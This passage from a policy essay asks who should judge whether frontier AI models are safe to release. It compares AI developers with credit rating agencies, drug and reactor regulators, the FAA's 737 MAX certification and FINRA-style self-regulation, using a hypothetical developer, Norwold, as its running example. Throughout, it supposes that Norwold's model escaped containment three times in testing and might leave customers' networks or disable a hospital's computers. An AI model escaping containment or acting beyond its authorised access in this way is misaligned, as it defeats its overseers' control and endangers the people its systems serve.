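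Another option is to place outside experts inside the company. Amodei called for embedded evaluators in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic committed to having them, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would too, the news agency ANI reported. An evaluator at Norwold could have learned of the three escapes on the day they happened, without waiting for a published summary. But a company that admits evaluators voluntarily can choose them, limit what they see and send them away.

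The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission avoids this problem by stationing inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant. The operator must give them the same access it gives its regular staff, and the commission reassigns them after several years so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect. A law could require developers to admit government-appointed evaluators who have no veto. Norwold would still make the decision, but somebody outside its chain of command would know what it had decided and why.

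The speed of change is a stronger argument against written technical rules than against letting officials use their judgement. A regulation that prescribed Norwold's containment test might be out of date within a year. An official who examined each model wouldn't need such a regulation, although companies would find her decisions harder to predict.

### A law that already draws this line

The evidence that better boards lead to safer decisions is weak and comes mostly from banks. Credit rating agencies are a closer test, because US law regulates the conditions in which they rate credit but forbids officials to regulate the ratings themselves.

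A rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay a debt and publishes a grade, with AAA the highest. The borrower usually pays for the rating, so an agency that grades harshly may lose the customer to a rival. The agency's analysts are in much the same position as Norwold's safety staff, whose employer also profits from a favourable judgement.

A 2006 Act gave the SEC power over credit rating agencies' record-keeping and their safeguards against conflicts of interest, according to the SEC's *Credit Rating Agencies*. But *§ 78o–7* of the U.S. Code bars the SEC and the states from regulating "the substance of credit ratings" or the methods behind them. It also bars the agencies from suggesting that the government has endorsed them.

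By then the agencies had given top grades to thousands of bad investments. Many were collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which are bundles of debt sold in slices. Within two years the agencies had downgraded 90% of the AAA-rated CDOs issued between 2005 and 2007, and 80% had fallen to speculative grade, according to Senate figures cited in *The Financial Crisis and Corporate Credit Ratings* (deHaan, 2016). *Ratings Reform* (2011) blames the agencies' oligopoly, their near-immunity from lawsuits and their payment by issuers. Moody's had also become a listed company in 2000, after which its corporate ratings grew more generous to issuers than those of its rival S&P.

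The collapse is not a fair test of regulating conditions, because the mass downgrades began in July 2007, just after the SEC's late-June deadline for bringing its rules under the 2006 Act into effect. The failed ratings show what can happen when people with a conflict of interest make judgements with almost no supervision.

In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the U.S. Congress found that inaccurate ratings had contributed significantly to the mismanagement of risk by financial institutions and investors. It kept the ban on regulating the substance of ratings but tightened the conditions in which agencies make them:

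- the SEC must write rules to keep sales and marketing considerations from influencing ratings;
- the compliance officer's pay may not depend on the agency's financial performance;
- the board must approve the rating methods, and at least half of its members must be independent;
- the chief executive must attest to a yearly report on internal controls;
- the SEC must examine each agency every year, including whether it follows its own methods;
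- each agency must publish how its past ratings turned out.

The SEC can also suspend an agency from rating a class of securities if the agency lacks the resources to rate that class with integrity. In deciding, it must consider whether the agency's ratings in that class have been inaccurate over a sustained period. This brings officials close to judging the substance of ratings, but they judge a long record and leave each rating to the agency.

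Researchers disagree about whether ratings improved. Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, found no evidence that corporate bond ratings became more accurate. The agencies gave lower ratings, and the odds of a false warning (a low rating for a bond that didn't default) became 1.84 times as high, according to the CFA Institute's *Impact of the Dodd–Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (2015). The agencies faced penalties for rating bonds too high but not for rating them too low, so low ratings were safer for them.

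deHaan used a wider set of measures, including how stable ratings were and how early they warned of a default. He found that corporate ratings after the crisis were at least as good as before, and on most tests better. Lenders relied on them less anyway, probably because the failures on CDOs had damaged the agencies' reputation. Jankowitsch, Ottonello and Subrahmanyam, in *Regulation, Asset Complexity, and the Informativeness of Credit Ratings*, studied how market prices responded to rating changes. They found that ratings became more informative after Dodd-Frank, but not for highly complex assets.

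None of these results isolates the effect of the conflict-of-interest and board rules, because Dodd-Frank also made the rating agencies easier to sue and followed a crisis that had badly damaged their reputations. The finding on complex assets is discouraging for AI, since frontier models are harder to understand than almost any bond.

Frontier developers also get less feedback than rating agencies. Some borrowers default every year, so anyone can compare an agency's grades with what happened. If Norwold misjudges the chance of a catastrophe, the first clear evidence may be the catastrophe itself. A law could partly make up for this by requiring forecasts of more frequent events. Norwold might have to predict how often its model would try to leave customers' networks, then publish the actual rate a year later. A run of bad forecasts would give officials a reason to examine Norwold's methods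 more closely.

### What goes wrong when officials decide

Ball opposes a central AI regulator because of the people who would try to influence it. AI threatens the incomes of lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies, which are among the most powerful interest groups in American politics. If one agency controlled frontier models, each group would know whom to lobby. Lawyers might ask for a rule requiring a licensed lawyer to check any legal document an AI system writes, which would protect their fees whether or not it improved safety. The developers would lobby too, and officials who know less than the companies tend to defer to them.

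A legislature could reduce this danger by limiting the agency to catastrophic risk, which would give it no authority over legal documents. Ball also acknowledges that almost any technology regulation attracts lobbying, so private regulators would have to resist it too.

The events of 2026 show that officials may use power over AI for purposes other than safety. But the Pentagon and the Commerce Department acted under procurement and export-control laws, without any statute on AI safety, so refusing to create a power over releases doesn't stop officials from improvising one. A law that defined the danger, required published reasons and allowed a quick appeal might restrain them more than having no such law.

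Whether official approval shields a company from blame depends on how legislators write the statute. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter had burst in a patient's artery during surgery. The Supreme Court held that the patient couldn't sue the manufacturer under state law over the design, because the FDA had approved the device. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Court let a musician who had lost her arm sue a drug company over an FDA-approved warning label. Congress had expressly overridden state requirements for medical devices but not for drugs. A licensing law for AI could say that approval is no defence when a model injures someone.

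### When a well-run company takes too much risk

Even if Norwold has excellent directors, no personal conflicts and the best testers, it may release too many dangerous models, because it keeps the profits and outsiders suffer most of the damage.

To see how much this matters, suppose a company called Norwold is considering releasing a hundred models, ten of which are dangerous. Each model would bring in $3 billion. Each dangerous one would also do $50 billion of damage, of which Norwold would have to pay $2 billion. Norwold's testers correctly identify nine of the ten, but it releases all hundred because even a dangerous model brings in more than Norwold has to pay for the damage. The models bring in $300 billion and do $500 billion of damage, a net loss to society of $200 billion.

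An official who knows less blocks only six of the dangerous models, along with 20 harmless ones. The remaining 74 models bring in $222 billion and do $200 billion of damage, so society gains $22 billion. She still does much better than Norwold because she counts all the damage.

If each dangerous model did only $5 billion of damage, Norwold's choices would leave society $250 billion better off, compared with $202 billion for the official's. The two would do equally well if each dangerous model did $13 billion of damage. The case for letting officials overrule Norwold therefore depends on how bad the worst outcomes are, as well as on who knows more, so it is strongest for catastrophes and weak for ordinary defects.

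Defenders of the proposal can reply that the law could change what Norwold considers when it makes decisions. The law could make Norwold pay for more of the damage, or require its directors to put public safety ahead of profit, as OpenAI's agreement with California does. Norwold's staff may also care about people who will never own shares in the company. But no court can collect more than Norwold is worth, and nobody can verify whether its directors really put safety first.

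Ball thinks developers should pay if their own model escapes during testing and defrauds people, but he would limit their liability when a customer misuses a model. He compares such misuse to fraud committed by telephone, for which victims can't sue the phone company. Under this distinction, Norwold would be liable if its model disabled a hospital's computers without anyone telling it to, but might not be if a customer had ordered the attack. Lawsuits of this kind are also an expensive way to compensate victims, who by most estimates receive only about half of the money awarded.

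### Medicines, reactors and aircraft

In several dangerous industries, the state judges safety itself. Since 1962, US law has required a company to show that a new drug is safe and, through well-controlled trials, that it works before selling it. In 1960, a new FDA reviewer named Frances Kelsey received an application for thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. She found the evidence of safety inadequate and kept asking for more, despite repeated pressure from the company. The drug turned out to cause severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly outside the United States.

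Kelsey knew less about thalidomide than its maker did, and her first concern was nerve damage, not birth defects. But an official doesn't need to know more than a company to see that the company hasn't proved its case. This is the best answer to the claim that safety judgements must stay with the people who know most. An official who couldn't have designed the test herself could still refuse to let Norwold release its model until it explained why the three escapes wouldn't happen in a hospital.

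Such caution means patients may suffer or die while they wait for a drug that works. Drugs also differ from AI models in ways that make approval easier. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that drug development changes little from year to year, and that a pill rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory. They compare AI developers with banks, where one failure in the company's processes can make a safe product risky overnight. A single approval before release would not protect against that danger, since Norwold could change its model or weaken its monitoring the next day.

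Ball and Ramakrishnan place nuclear-style regulation at the strict end of the options for AI. Each nuclear plant needs a licence for its site, operators need formal training, and inspections are ongoing. Critics blame these requirements for much of the cost of American reactors. Utilities have finished only a handful since the 1980s, though high interest rates and slow growth in electricity demand also discouraged them. Not building a reactor can also do harm if a coal plant runs in its place. AI developers make a similar argument when they warn that a delay would help a less careful rival.

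For large passenger aircraft, regulators require any catastrophic failure to be extremely improbable, which official guidance puts at about once in a billion flying hours. Engineers calculate this figure from the failure rates of the parts, because nobody could establish it by flying one plane. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. Nobody can yet divide a neural network into independent parts with known failure rates, and testing Norwold's model as a whole to the same standard would take about three billion runs without an escape.

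Officials in these industries can judge safety partly because engineers and doctors agreed on ways to measure it. But the rules sometimes came before the agreement. The demand for well-controlled trials pushed drug companies to run better ones, and a legal duty to prove containment might likewise push AI developers to find better ways to test it.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't have enough staff to check everything when it certifies aircraft, so it authorises some of the manufacturers' employees to do part of the work on its behalf. At Boeing, these employees made findings for the government while the company paid their salaries. In an internal survey in 2016, 39% of respondents reported undue pressure.

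Boeing added software to the 737 MAX that automatically pushed the nose down based on a single sensor. It made the software more powerful late in development, but the FAA officials who decided what pilots needed to learn didn't know about the change. Bad sensor readings set off the software on two planes, which crashed within five months of each other. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency, and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion.

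Opponents of leaving safety judgements to developers can point out that Boeing's employees had strong reasons to keep the project on schedule. Supporters can answer that the FAA certified the plane, so requiring official approval by law didn't prevent the crashes. Approval may have made them more likely, because airlines and foreign regulators trusted it. An AI regulator that depended on Norwold for information could approve a dangerous model in the same way.

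In December 2020, Congress changed both the conditions and the judgement. It required the FAA to approve the individual company employees who act on the agency's behalf, prohibited companies from interfering with them, and made manufacturers disclose more about safety-critical systems. It also barred the FAA from delegating certain decisions on new critical features until it had checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots would react. Congress kept delegation because the FAA still couldn't do all the work itself.

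### Private regulators

Ball proposes leaving the judgement to competing private bodies. A government commission would license them, and each would write its own safety standards for AI. Norwold could choose one and submit to a yearly audit, or join none. If it joined and met the standards, people harmed by a customer's misuse of its models couldn't sue it unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. California's SB 813 sets up a similar system but gives developers much less protection in court.

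Rating agencies are an uncomfortable precedent, since they were also private bodies competing for business from those they assessed. As a safeguard, Ball proposes that if the commission revokes a lax body's licence, every developer that body has certified loses its legal protection. Norwold would then have a reason to avoid a body known for leniency. But the commission might hesitate to use this power, which Ball himself calls a blunt instrument, because it would remove protection from several careful companies along with one careless one.

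Thomas would make membership compulsory. His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American brokers under the SEC's supervision. Google proposed a version of this idea in June 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed one in July, and Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop another.

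In Thomas's version, the board would have two or three more independent governors than industry-elected ones. Only the board could remove its members, so they would be safer from political pressure than the heads of federal agencies, whom the president can now dismiss at will. A levy on companies that supply compute would pay for the staff. A federal supervisor could ask the body for a rule by a set date and write its own if the response was inadequate. Norwold's head of safety might need a licence from the body to sign off its tests. If she lost it, she might have to leave her profession, which would give her a reason to refuse a chief executive who wanted to rush.

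Thomas's body would do much more than regulate conditions, because models would have to pass its safety evaluations before deployment, even if only the developer's own staff used them. Tests that Norwold must pass work like a licence, whoever runs them. The industry would provide the knowledge, but the company would no longer make the final judgement.

The Cato Institute objects that such a body would gradually become a government agency. Congress set up self-regulation for stock exchanges in 1934, and William O. Douglas, who became SEC chairman three years later, described the government as keeping "the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door". By 1975, Congress had responded to gaps in the exchanges' performance by expanding the SEC's control over their rules and penalties. The Constitution also favors government involvement, since Congress can't give a private body coercive power without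 government oversight. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, the D.C. Circuit held at an early stage of the case that FINRA probably couldn't use a fast procedure to expel a member before the SEC had reviewed the expulsion. If the AI body could block a release, each blocked developer might demand the same review, and the body would lose the speed that justified making it private.

Cato instead proposes several smaller bodies, each specialising in one danger and answering to the agency that already deals with it. One for cyberattacks might answer to the federal cybersecurity agency, and one for biological risks to the health department. These bodies would design and run tests, while the government would decide whether to suspend a model or punish a company, or review such decisions before they took effect. This division would suit a model with one known danger. It is less clear which body would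 handle Norwold's three escapes, since an escape might lead to a cyberattack, some other harm or no harm at all.

Thomas concedes that Congress could give an ordinary agency high salaries, industry funding and faster procedures. He doubts that it would, because Congress has never given an agency all three but has repeatedly created self-regulatory bodies that have them.

### Licences, and the view of former insiders

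Altman once favoured licensing, telling a Senate committee in May 2023 that he would create an agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability and revoke the licences of companies that broke safety standards. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would have barred developers from releasing an advanced model unless they took part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy.

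A licence lets officials act before the damage is done, which matters most when the damage can't be repaired. But officials need a standard to apply. Without one, an official might block Norwold's model because it made her nervous, or approve it because the company's engineers sounded confident. Applicants would also have to pay for tests and lawyers, so licences could protect the largest developers from new competitors.

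Some of the strongest criticism of leaving developers to judge comes from people who worked with them. In May 2024 Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who had dismissed Altman, wrote in *The Economist* that self-governance can't reliably withstand the pressure of profit. OpenAI's unusual structure was designed to withstand that pressure, and in their experience it failed. In early June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which argued that special corporate structures were not enough to overcome companies' financial reasons to avoid oversight.

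These critics had seen how the companies worked, though some had lost disputes inside them. Their testimony counts against voluntary arrangements and the belief that a well-designed board is enough, but it doesn't show that officials should approve every model. Toner and McCauley wanted governments to regulate, but warned against rules that would shield established companies from competition. The employees asked developers to stop using contracts to silence critics and to let staff take their concerns to the board, regulators and independent experts. A legislature could make those requests binding and still let developers decide whether to release a model.
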